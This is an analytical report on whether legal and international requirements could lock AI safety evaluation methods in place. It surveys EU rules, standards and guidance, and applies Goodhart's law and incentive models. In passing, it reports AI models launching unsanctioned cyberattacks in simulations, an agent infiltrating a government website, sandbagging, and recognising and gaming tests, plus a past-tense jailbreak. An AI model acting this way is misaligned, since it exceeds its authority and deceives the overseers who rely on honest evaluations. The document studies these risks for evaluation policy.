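# Ossification of AI safety evaluation methods under international compliance requirements

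## What AI safety evaluations are, and what it means for a test method to ossify

An AI safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model can do, what harm it tends to do, or what harm its safeguards prevent. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run evaluations before releasing a model and let some outside groups test it too. The results help developers decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with which protections. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by AI scientists from several countries, describes capability evaluations as almost universal but varying greatly in rigour, and evaluation as an immature field.

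Governments are now writing such tests into law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them. Nine countries and the EU have also formed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science to agree on methods, and its guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, aims for internationally recognised approaches. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of AI companies, warns that auditing could become a checkbox exercise or fall behind, because standards take years to change while AI capabilities change within months. A test has ossified when it stays in force after better ones exist.

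### The main kinds of evaluation

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets evaluators compare models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has a suite of 95 narrow cybersecurity tasks in four difficulty tiers. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks on average, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7.

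Those figures measure what a model can do when asked. Measuring its propensities, such as whether it would attack a system without being told to, requires a different test. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software the target relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

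In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. Researchers have found that simply putting a harmful request into the past tense can get round a model's safety training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than a hundred experts. Red-teamers can adapt their attacks to the model they are testing, which a fixed benchmark does not allow. But this makes the results less repeatable, since they vary with who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. A red team may also find nothing because it did not look hard enough.

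A safeguard test checks whether a particular protection works. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes one evaluation in which researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini prompts about suicide at several levels of risk. All three reliably refused the high-risk "how-to" questions and answered the very low-risk factual ones, but they differed in how they handled questions between those levels. The International Network puts safeguard tests and red-teaming in one category, and the two overlap a good deal.

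Human uplift studies come closest to measuring the harm itself. Evaluators compare people who have the model with people who have only the usual means, such as internet search, to see whether the first group gets further with a dangerous task. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) relays a hypothetical example from the researcher Righetti, in which a randomised controlled trial tests whether non-experts could create bioweapons. He recommends starting from the result that would persuade policymakers to act and working backwards to a practical test.

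All of these are behavioural tests, which judge a model by its outputs and what people can do with them. In an interpretability audit, researchers examine the model's internal computations for goals or knowledge that its outputs may not show. A safety case is a broader, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Critics of compulsory testing often have methods like these two in mind when they speak of better alternatives.

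### How a test can mislead

Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for instance by rewriting prompts or letting it reason for longer. An evaluator who does too little may conclude that a model lacks an ability it has, while one who does too much can fit the prompts so closely to the test items that the score means little outside the test. The International Network therefore advises evaluators to split a test into three parts: two to five items to explore by hand, roughly 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% held back until the final run. It also recommends scoring all models the same way but not always giving them the same prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another is capable of. A regulator who fixes the prompt in a rule therefore gets scores that are comparable but possibly wrong.

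Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A model may score well on a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science because it has learned shortcuts for picking answers. Test results may also fail to carry over to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

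A test is saturated when the best models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. This is a bigger problem for ranking models than for checking whether they meet a threshold. If a rule depends only on whether a model can do some dangerous thing, a near-perfect score is enough to show that it can, though the score doesn't indicate what capabilities the next model might add.

Contamination means that test questions or answers have got into a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) notes that, according to OpenAI's own technical report, GPT-4's training set accidentally included several standard benchmarks. Keeping questions or answers private reduces the risk.

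### Ossification, and three things it is not

A test method ossifies when a legal requirement keeps it in use after better methods exist. Evaluators also keep old tests out of habit, or because the tests are cheap and everyone else reports them, but the law doesn't cause either of these. To show ossification, one has to show that evaluators would have switched methods without the requirement.

A test that was bad from the start has not ossified. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a model's performance on safety benchmarks does not indicate how it will perform after deployment. If that is right, lawmakers are already making a mistake when they first require benchmarks, and faster revision would help only if a sounder test were available.

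A high cost doesn't make a test obsolete, and an expensive test may still be the best one available. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) report in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that running HELM, a large benchmark suite, once on 30 models in 2022 took $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours on high-end chips for the open ones. Whether a regulator may demand that much effort is a question of proportionality, which Mougan, Morlock and Aguirre (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, frame as weighing the burden of an evaluation against the risk information it yields. Cheap tests are probably more likely to stay in use after they become obsolete, since hardly anyone objects to them.

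Cheating is also different from an outdated test, because the remedy is enforcement rather than a new test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed the car's performance until the test was over. A better-designed test might have caught them. The distinction is less clear with AI. Gasser and colleagues point out that a model can optimise for test conditions without anyone instructing it to, so a result can be deceptive even if nobody at the company intended to deceive.

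### The claim in five links

The fear that international rules will ossify AI testing consists of several linked claims, each of which can be checked against evidence separately.

The chain starts when lawmakers or standards bodies name or favour a method. They can favour one without requiring it. For example, a law may grant a presumption of conformity, which treats developers who follow a listed standard as compliant until someone shows otherwise, so they have little reason to do anything else. A method can also be favoured because it is convenient. The International Network chose automated evaluations for its guide, leaving out uplift and propensity studies for now, and warns that automation can steer evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. Evidence for this link would include a legal text that lists a particular benchmark, or regulators who readily accept one method and question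 every other. The link fails if the law states only an aim and developers satisfy regulators in quite different ways. According to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), the EU so far counts against the link, because the Act imposes a duty to evaluate but leaves its technical meaning open.

Next, the method has to lose value. Gasser and colleagues propose watching for abrupt saturation, a shrinking spread among the top systems, contamination, and benchmark gains that diverge from real-world outcomes. Divergence from outcomes is the most informative sign and the hardest to detect, since it requires data on harm after release. A test can also lose value through evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A test would be evidence against this link if its scores kept predicting harm through several generations of models, or if evaluators could restore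 its value by replacing the questions.

A decayed test does little lasting damage if someone replaces it promptly, so the claim also depends on rules being slow to change. There is good reason to expect this, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that the best systems improve from month to month while major legislation typically takes years. Researchers could measure the lag between the date when there is both good evidence against a test and a usable replacement, and the date the rule changes. A lag longer than a generation or two of models would support this part of the claim.

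But the people who set test requirements have sometimes widened what a test covers. Weidinger and colleagues recount how the idea of a car's "crashworthiness" expanded in Europe to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar change in medicine, where a 1993 guideline from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made the inclusion of women in drug trials a standing expectation. AI regulators, however, might have to make such changes within months, which was not necessary in either field.

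At this point the method has already ossified. A further claim is that better methods suffer because staff, computing time and access to models move from them to the required one. The best evidence would be a comparison of developers before and after a rule takes effect, with firms outside its reach as a control. If the claim is right, hours spent on the required test would rise and hours spent on other work, such as interpretability, would fall. If the rule brings in new money and both grow, this claim is wrong. Concentration on one method doesn't by itself show that a rule diverted effort, because it can arise with very little regulatory pressure. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, found that a single benchmark, BBQ, accounted for 96.4% of all bias evaluation at a time when the EU's duties had barely begun to apply.

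The argument is that international recognition makes each of these problems worse. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts test results from another, and a country that wants a better test must either persuade its partners or ask developers to test twice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists protracted negotiations and less regulatory experimentation among the drawbacks of coordination. Anyone who trains a model to pass a test also gains more if the test is shared. Still, ten members may notice a failing test sooner than one would, and they can share the cost of a new one, so recognition could slow revision while making decay easier to spot. Evidence for the argument would be shared methods that change more slowly than comparable national ones, or a government that shelves a better test because its partners would not accept the results. Members freely adding newer tests of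 their own would be evidence against it.

### The case for shared requirements

Those who want binding, common tests are responding to a problem described in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026): companies define, run and enforce the evaluations that should constrain their own release decisions. Based on conversations with evaluators, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* reports that commercial incentives lead big technology companies to favour tests of performance and of problems that could embarrass them over tests of safety issues that might matter more to society. Drug companies, by contrast, must meet a regulator's standards of evidence.

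Outside evaluators have little leverage to change this. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators describe a field with no standards for how they work with companies or what goes into their reports. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days with GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. It got four and cut the scope of its work. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

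If every developer picks its own tasks, elicitation and scoring, the results aren't comparable, and nobody can tell which of two models is more dangerous. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) shares the worry about box-checking, but it also treats the lack of agreed audit procedures as a risk, because without them regulators can't evaluate compliance and companies can't demonstrate it. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* warns of a patchwork of overlapping national regimes. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a guest article on the OECD's AI policy site, adds that evaluations that vary little between regions could cut companies' costs and make it easier for new ones to enter the market.

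Together, these points are a strong objection to the ossification argument. Without a required test, developers may choose their own tests under a release deadline, and a required test can be better than that even if it is somewhat outdated. People who make the ossification argument tend to compare required tests with open competition in which better methods win.

The two positions are sometimes compatible, however. AEF-1 concerns the conditions of an evaluation, such as the time available and conflicts of interest, and a rule of that kind could bind developers without locking in a test method. Comparable results would also require common scoring and at least some common tasks, and those tasks become outdated.

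### What the different kinds of evidence can show

The evidence on ossification is mostly indirect because no rule on AI testing is old enough to provide a complete case. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied only since August 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how the new requirements would affect practice.

Legal texts can show whether a rule names a method and who may amend it, but regulators' practice may differ from the text. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that once people know how they will be assessed, they optimise for the measure and neglect the goal behind it. This is a reason to expect tests to become less informative over time, but it doesn't predict how quickly that will happen.

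Regulators have required tests of drugs, secure computer products and chemicals for decades, long enough for methods to become outdated and for rules to change or fail to change. AI testing lacks that history. The security and chemical regimes also include international recognition of test results. But an AI model can adapt to its tests, whereas a drug cannot, so the records of these older fields may understate how quickly AI tests stop being useful.

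Measurements of AI tests, such as how soon scores reach the ceiling, are direct evidence of whether the tests lose value. If no law required a test, these measurements can show that it decayed but not that a rule kept it in use. Trials of hidden or rotating questions, or of tests that regulators run themselves, can show whether evaluators can slow the decay. State-of-the-art clauses require the best current method without naming it, and their legal record is evidence on whether a rule can be binding without specifying a method.

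Effort is harder to observe because companies disclose little about their internal safety work. Studies of crowding out, and of how early standards affected other young sciences, can help, but they depend on a guess about what researchers would have done without the rule.

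## What current rules and international guidance require

In the EU, companies that develop the most capable AI models must by law evaluate them, and the European Commission can fine those that don't. The first step in the ossification argument depends on whether such duties also specify the evaluation method. So far, lawmakers, standards bodies and government institutes have written little about which tests to run, and much more about who should test and how carefully.

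### Article 55 of the AI Act

The AI Act has one set of rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series. Providers, the companies that put a model on the market, have extra duties if the model poses "systemic risk", which broadly means it is among the most capable. Under Article 55(1)(a), they must evaluate such a model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing, including red-teaming. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

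It is hard for an evaluation method to be both standardised and state of the art. When researchers publish a better way to catch a model that deliberately underperforms on tests, their method is state of the art but not yet standardised. A standards body might adopt it two years later, by which time newer models may have learned to evade it.

The risk of ossification under Article 55 of the EU AI Act depends on how regulators read its requirement for "standardised" protocols "reflecting the state of the art". If they treat "reflecting the state of the art" as a condition that a protocol must keep meeting, an outdated test would no longer satisfy the Act, even if it were official, and Article 55 would itself guard against ossification. If they emphasise "standardised" instead, a developer with a better but unofficial method could have trouble showing compliance. However, "standardised" might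 mean only that a developer follows the same documented procedure each time, since the phrase doesn't say who must do the standardising.

The reading that protects against ossification seems the most natural, because the wording requires the protocols themselves to be state of the art. A cautious legal department would probably still prefer an officially approved protocol. The only kind of test the paragraph names is adversarial testing, a broad category that leaves the procedure open.

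### How a standard gains legal force

Official recognition would come from a harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, a provider that follows such a standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements that the standard covers.

The Commission first requests a standard, usually from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations with a joint AI committee called JTC 21. Experts from industry, academia and civil society draft the text, while Commission officials attend as observers. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the Act. If the standard passes, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, with an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. The presumption of conformity starts only then. According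 to the Commission, it shifts the burden to public authorities, which have to prove non-conformity.

Following the standard is voluntary, but a developer that runs the standard's test only has to show that it followed the document, while one that runs a newer test has to persuade a regulator that its method meets the law, even if the newer test finds more. Article 40 sets no expiry date for the presumption of conformity, so the older test keeps this advantage until someone revises or withdraws the standard.

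Harmonised standards are the most plausible way for a test to ossify in Europe, but this has not started for frontier models. Article 40 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models and requires the Commission to request standards for their obligations "as applicable". But the standards now in preparation deal with high-risk systems, so a frontier developer has no standard it can follow to be presumed compliant with Article 55.

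### The European standards so far

Standards for high-risk systems have come slowly. The Commission first asked for them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later moved to August 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first standard meant to support the Act, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

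CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as setting requirements for a quality management system, which concerns how a company organises its work and is very different from a model evaluation. *Horizon Scanner* (2026), from the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that providers who follow EN 18286 get a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published AI standards and 35 under development, with the European ones on risk management and trustworthiness still in draft. The Commission has also asked for specifications on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. These are more likely to contain test procedures, so if a European standard fixes a test method soon, it will probably be for something like recruitment software.

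Delays to the standards have already led the EU to change its law. In July 2026 it adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. Legislators explain in the recitals that late standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than they expected. No company has to follow a harmonised standard, but legislators evidently expect most companies to rely on them, or late standards would not have been a reason to postpone the duties.

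The new dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, which puts pressure on their drafters. CEN and CENELEC had already decided in October 2025 that a draft could skip its formal vote if it did well in the public consultation, known as the Enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the consultation would then be held for the next version, which JTC 21 would begin preparing immediately after publication. A standard could therefore take effect with faults that experts had already pointed out. However, critics of ossification want this kind of prompt revision, as long as the committee completes it.

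Outsiders may find it hard to check how EU standards for AI are being developed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up the openness of the process in November 2026. Researchers who know that a test is failing can object only if they can see that a committee is about to adopt it.

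### What the Code of Practice asks of evaluations

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out the detail for frontier models in ten safety and security commitments, from risk analysis to incident reporting. Signing is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Code gives no presumption of conformity, and its drafters state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

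Signatories commit to evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the drafters define as the forefront of research and beyond accepted best practice. Measure 3.2 gives examples of methods:

- question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations and benchmarks;
- red-teaming and other adversarial testing;
- human uplift studies;
- model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it;
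- simulations, and proxy evaluations that stand in for classified material.

The list is illustrative, so developers can use other methods that suit the model and the risk. But signatories must include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviour, which fixed benchmarks are poorly suited to finding.

Appendix 3 sets quality requirements for full evaluations before release. The results must have internal validity, meaning that they are accurate within the test itself. A developer could show this with large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, and measures to keep test data out of training. The results must also have external validity, meaning that they are a fair proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. To support this, a developer might document how the test environment differs from the real world. Other researchers must be able to reproduce the results,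 and the drafters mention technical evaluation standards as one possible aid.

These demands matter for ossification because a test can stop meeting them. A benchmark whose questions have leaked into training data no longer has internal validity, even if it was the best one available when the developer adopted it. A test loses external validity if models recognise it and behave differently as a result. A regulator could reject either test without an amendment to the Code.

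The appendix also requires developers to elicit at least as much capability from a model as the people likely to misuse it could, and to test it with tools and supporting software like those it will have in use. They must minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms during a test. Samwald and colleagues suggest changing the computing time or tools available to the model, or fine-tuning it, but leave the choice of technique open. Developers must also test safety mitigations, including under attack.

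The Code is more specific about the conditions under which evaluators work. Evaluators should have relevant expertise, enough computing power, and access that may extend to the model's internal activations and to a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, the same figure as in AEF-1. Qualified evaluators independent of the developer must also test the model. A developer that searched early and found nobody suitable can proceed without them, but must account for the extra uncertainty. A developer is also exempt from this external testing if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already counts as safe.

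Benchmark scores come closest to having legal consequences in this exemption. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the older model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for harm to occur, and know of nothing else about the model that would materially increase the risk. A considerably more dangerous model could pass the benchmark comparison if the benchmark is saturated. The Code requires these benchmarks to be state of the art, which should rule out a saturated one, and the developer has to justify the exemption to the Commission's AI Office. But the developer chooses the benchmarks, and it has a reason to keep one that lets it avoid an outside evaluation.

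The Code also favours capability tests. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must base the tiers on what a model can do and may also include what it tends to do. For loss of control, this order of priority seems backwards, since a very capable model might be safe if it had no tendency to resist its operators. Signatories must still test a model's tendencies where relevant, but capability tests are easier to connect to a tier.

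These requirements still allow a developer to change its tests. Each signatory must reassess its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. It must also keep the framework at least state of the art and log every change. The text also calls for recognizing alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently.

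The Code itself will change more slowly. According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the AI Office will review it at least every two years. A statement published on artificialintelligenceact.eu the day the final Code came out had urged the Commission to commit to regular updates and suggested that interval. But because the Code prescribes no particular benchmark, a developer can replace one between reviews without any amendment to the Code.

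### The International Network's guidance and NIST's draft

Other governments may copy the Code. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that its safety chapter could shape expectations for frontier AI worldwide. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is the body trying to agree on methods across borders, but its guidance is not binding.

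The Network's ten members met in San Diego in December 2025 and followed up in February with eight areas of consensus, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under this consensus, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, check results for faults, state their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. None of this commits a country to a particular test. The members and the industry representatives who joined them did not agree on how flexible report templates should be, and they left open whether every evaluation should start from a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm.

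In July the Network completed *Best Practice*, its guide to automated evaluations, to coincide with a meeting in Seoul. In these evaluations software, often another language model, grades the answers. The guide excludes uplift and propensity studies, red-teaming, assessments that need expert judgement, and agentic evaluations, in which a model uses tools to carry out long tasks. The simulations in which GPT-6 Astra launched unsanctioned supply-chain attacks would fall outside the guide both because they tested an agent and because they tested a propensity. The guide also does not cover how to build a new evaluation or interpret the results.

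The Network chose this scope because new outside evaluators will probably run automated tests first. To discourage evaluators from favouring whatever a machine can score, it advises them to decide deliberately whether to automate, to compare the machine's grades with human judgement on a sample of answers, and to combine automated tests with other kinds. A government that made the guide mandatory without these qualifications would be requiring the kinds of evaluation that are easiest to automate.

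Evaluators who follow the guide still have to choose their own benchmarks. The Network tells them to survey public benchmarks and check for saturation and contamination. It also points them to Inspect and Moonshot, two software packages that include many benchmarks, and suggests they consider whether others have reported results on the same benchmark. This is sensible advice for a small team, but it favors established benchmarks over new ones even without any legal requirement.

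Much of the guide builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2026 through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. CAISI invited comments until 31 March, including on when automated benchmarks are less useful than the alternatives. Like the guide, the draft focuses narrowly on automated benchmarks, and CAISI expects to produce guidelines for other types of evaluation later.

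The US influence goes back to the February consensus. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that the consensus reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, including the draft, and that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests in the Network. The July guide refers readers to AI 800-2 for detail on almost every topic, and its links lead to the initial public draft. One country's preliminary practices therefore became the basis of a ten-member guide in about six months. That is much faster than the European standards process, but it also means that ten governments now share the same starting point and any blind spots in it.

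The members seem to regard the guide as a starting point. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that agentic capabilities will be a particular focus next. Individual institutes have also taken up some of February's open questions. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems in realistic conditions, and France's advised evaluators with few resources to start with light tests and go deeper where they find a signal. Canada's argued for openness about methods, except where details such as cyber datasets could help attackers or contaminate later tests.

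### Australia's plan

Australia intends to go further than guidance and legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI. Its government announced this on 10 November 2026, the same day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had infiltrated a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties companies would have: maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks, and respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes. A new regulator would enforce these duties with significant penalties, drawing on the technical expertise of the Australian AI Safety Institute.

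There is no draft law yet, and the government has not defined what an independent evaluation would involve. The duty to respond to updated standards looks like an attempt to avoid ossification, since companies would have to keep up with changes without a new act of parliament each time. Whether it works will depend on who updates the standards and how often. Australia belongs to the International Network, so its regulator could easily adopt the Network's guide as its definition of a proper evaluation. That would give legal weight to a document written to help new evaluators get started.

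### How much is fixed, and how more could be

None of these texts requires a frontier developer to run a particular benchmark. The EU requires developers to evaluate their models and to do adversarial testing of some kind. Companies that sign the Code must also meet standards of rigour, use outside evaluators and define measurable capability tiers. These requirements are weak evidence that evaluation methods have already ossified. However, the texts favour capability tests and automated scoring, and that preference could outlast any individual benchmark.

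A harmonised standard for general-purpose models is the clearest way that a method could become fixed. If the standard specified a particular test, Article 40 would immediately give that test a legal advantage. If it set only requirements for validity and elicitation, as Appendix 3 does, the test could change without a change to the standard. This choice is important because European standards are progressing slowly, and a committee that takes three years to produce a text can't be relied on to replace a benchmark that lasts only one year.

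An international standard could take the same route. The European Commission prefers to build on international standards where they fit, and CEN can adopt one in full under an agreement with the global body ISO. The Commission does reject some, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on quality management. It asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the Act. Under the Code, signatories may also be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions.

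Regulators could also entrench a method without a written requirement, by accepting familiar benchmarks more readily than other tests. The EU has had enforcement powers over frontier models only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether this is happening there.

| Instrument | Binding? | Method named or left open | Revision procedure and interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55(1)(a) | Yes, for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Names adversarial testing; otherwise open, but protocols must be standardised and reflect the state of the art | New EU legislation; no fixed interval |
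| EN 18286, harmonised standard under Article 40 | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 | Covers quality management, not model tests | CEN and CENELEC write a new version, which the Commission reviews |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary; no presumption of conformity | Lists methods as examples; requires open-ended testing, and benchmarks for the "similarly safe" exemption | AI Office reviews the Code at least every two years; signatories reassess their own frameworks at least every 12 months |
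| International Network's *Best Practice* | No, guidance | Automated evaluations; choice of benchmark left open | Further guides planned, with attention to agentic capabilities |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No, voluntary | Automated benchmark evaluations | Public comments closed on 31 March 2026; guidelines for other types of evaluation expected |
| Australia's proposed standards | Planned as binding; no draft law yet | Independent evaluation, not yet defined | Companies would have to respond to updated standards; interval not announced |

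## The theoretical argument that required tests outlive their usefulness

Current rules name few tests, so the fear that AI testing will ossify still rests mostly on theory. Some of that theory is about how a test loses its value or draws effort away from other work, and the rest is about why companies and regulators would keep such a test after learning of its problems. All of it depends on assumptions, some of which fit AI testing better than others.

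### Goodhart's law

In its original form, from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, Goodhart's law holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only a proxy, and allows anything whose proxy reaches some threshold. For AI, the goal would be a model's safety in use, the proxy its test score, and the threshold a pass mark.

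Regressional Goodhart affects every test to some degree, because no test measures safety perfectly. If a score is true safety plus random noise, the top scorers tend to be both safer and luckier than average. When safety and noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally across models, a model that scores two points above average is, on average, only one point safer than average. But a higher score still indicates a safer model, so a regulator can compensate with a higher pass mark. The gap also doesn't widen as the test ages, so this variant can't make a test obsolete by itself.

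Extremal Goodhart is more of a threat, because it gets worse as models change. A relationship that holds under ordinary conditions may break down under extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for, so its readings no longer track wind damage. Similarly, evaluators may have validated a safety test on models that couldn't tell they were being tested. If later models can tell, the link between score and behaviour may no longer hold. The problem doesn't arise if new models resemble the old ones in the respects that matter, or if evaluators keep checking the link.

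In causal Goodhart, someone raises the score without advancing the goal. A teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills weakens the connection between their scores and everything else they know. A developer does much the same by training a model to refuse dangerous requests that are worded like those in a benchmark. A test avoids this problem if the only practical way to score higher is to make the model safer, but that is hard to achieve with a fixed set of questions.

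Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from the regulator's. The standard example, which may be untrue, is that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. In a better-documented case from 1989, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating. This variant is the most closely connected to legal requirements, because they give companies a reason to want a high score. The effect is weaker if companies can't see the questions beforehand or if cheating is likely to hurt them more than it helps.

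The damage also depends on how far the measure can diverge from the goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of these gaps. The paper distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Goodhart's law is more likely to hold when the tail is long, meaning that very large gaps are not especially rare. For a safety test, a long tail would mean that a few models score very well but are very dangerous, perhaps because they behave well only when they recognise a test.

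A pass mark somewhat limits the pressure to raise scores, because a company gains nothing legally by exceeding it. An easy test may therefore lose its usefulness slowly, but it provides little protection.

### Effort that moves to the checked task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who have several duties when the employer can measure only some of them. One of their examples is teachers whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills in the exam. Holmstrom and Milgrom argued more generally that incentives affect where people direct their attention as well as how hard they work.

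A small example with made-up numbers shows how this could work for AI. A developer puts effort *a* into a test that the regulator checks and effort *b* into safety work that nobody checks, such as interpretability audits. Each unit of either is worth 6 to the developer, in avoided accidents and a better reputation. The regulator also charges a penalty *p* for each unit by which *a* falls short of some high target. The developer's costs are

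*a*²/2 + *b*²/2 + *ab*/2.

The last term makes the two tasks substitutes: the same staff and computers do both, so more of one raises the cost of doing more of the other. The developer adds effort to each task until the next unit costs as much as it brings in:

*a* + *b*/2 = 6 + *p*
*b* + *a*/2 = 6

The solution is *a* = 4 + 4*p*/3 and *b* = 4 − 2*p*/3. Without a penalty, the developer puts 4 units into each task. The table also gives the results for independent tasks, where the last cost term is zero, and for complements, where it is negative and work on one task makes the other easier.

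| Penalty | Substitutes (checked / unchecked) | Independent (checked / unchecked) | Complements (checked / unchecked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 / 4 | 6 / 6 | 12 / 12 |
| 3 | 8 / 2 | 9 / 6 | 16 / 14 |
| 6 | 12 / 0 | 12 / 6 | 20 / 16 |

When the tasks are substitutes, a penalty of 6 raises total effort from 8 to 12 but reduces unchecked work to zero. So a rule can divert effort from unchecked work even if companies spend more on safety after it takes effect.

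The diversion can still benefit the public. Each extra point of penalty adds 4/3 of a unit of checked work and removes 2/3 of a unit of unchecked work, so the public gains as long as a unit of checked work does more than half as much good as a unit of unchecked work. A new test may well meet that condition, then stop meeting it as Goodhart effects make the test less useful. The same penalty would then reduce safety, even though the rule hadn't changed.

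Holmstrom and Milgrom derive this condition in general form. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits to the employer of a little more measured and unmeasured effort, the best reward for measured effort is

(*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / [1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)].

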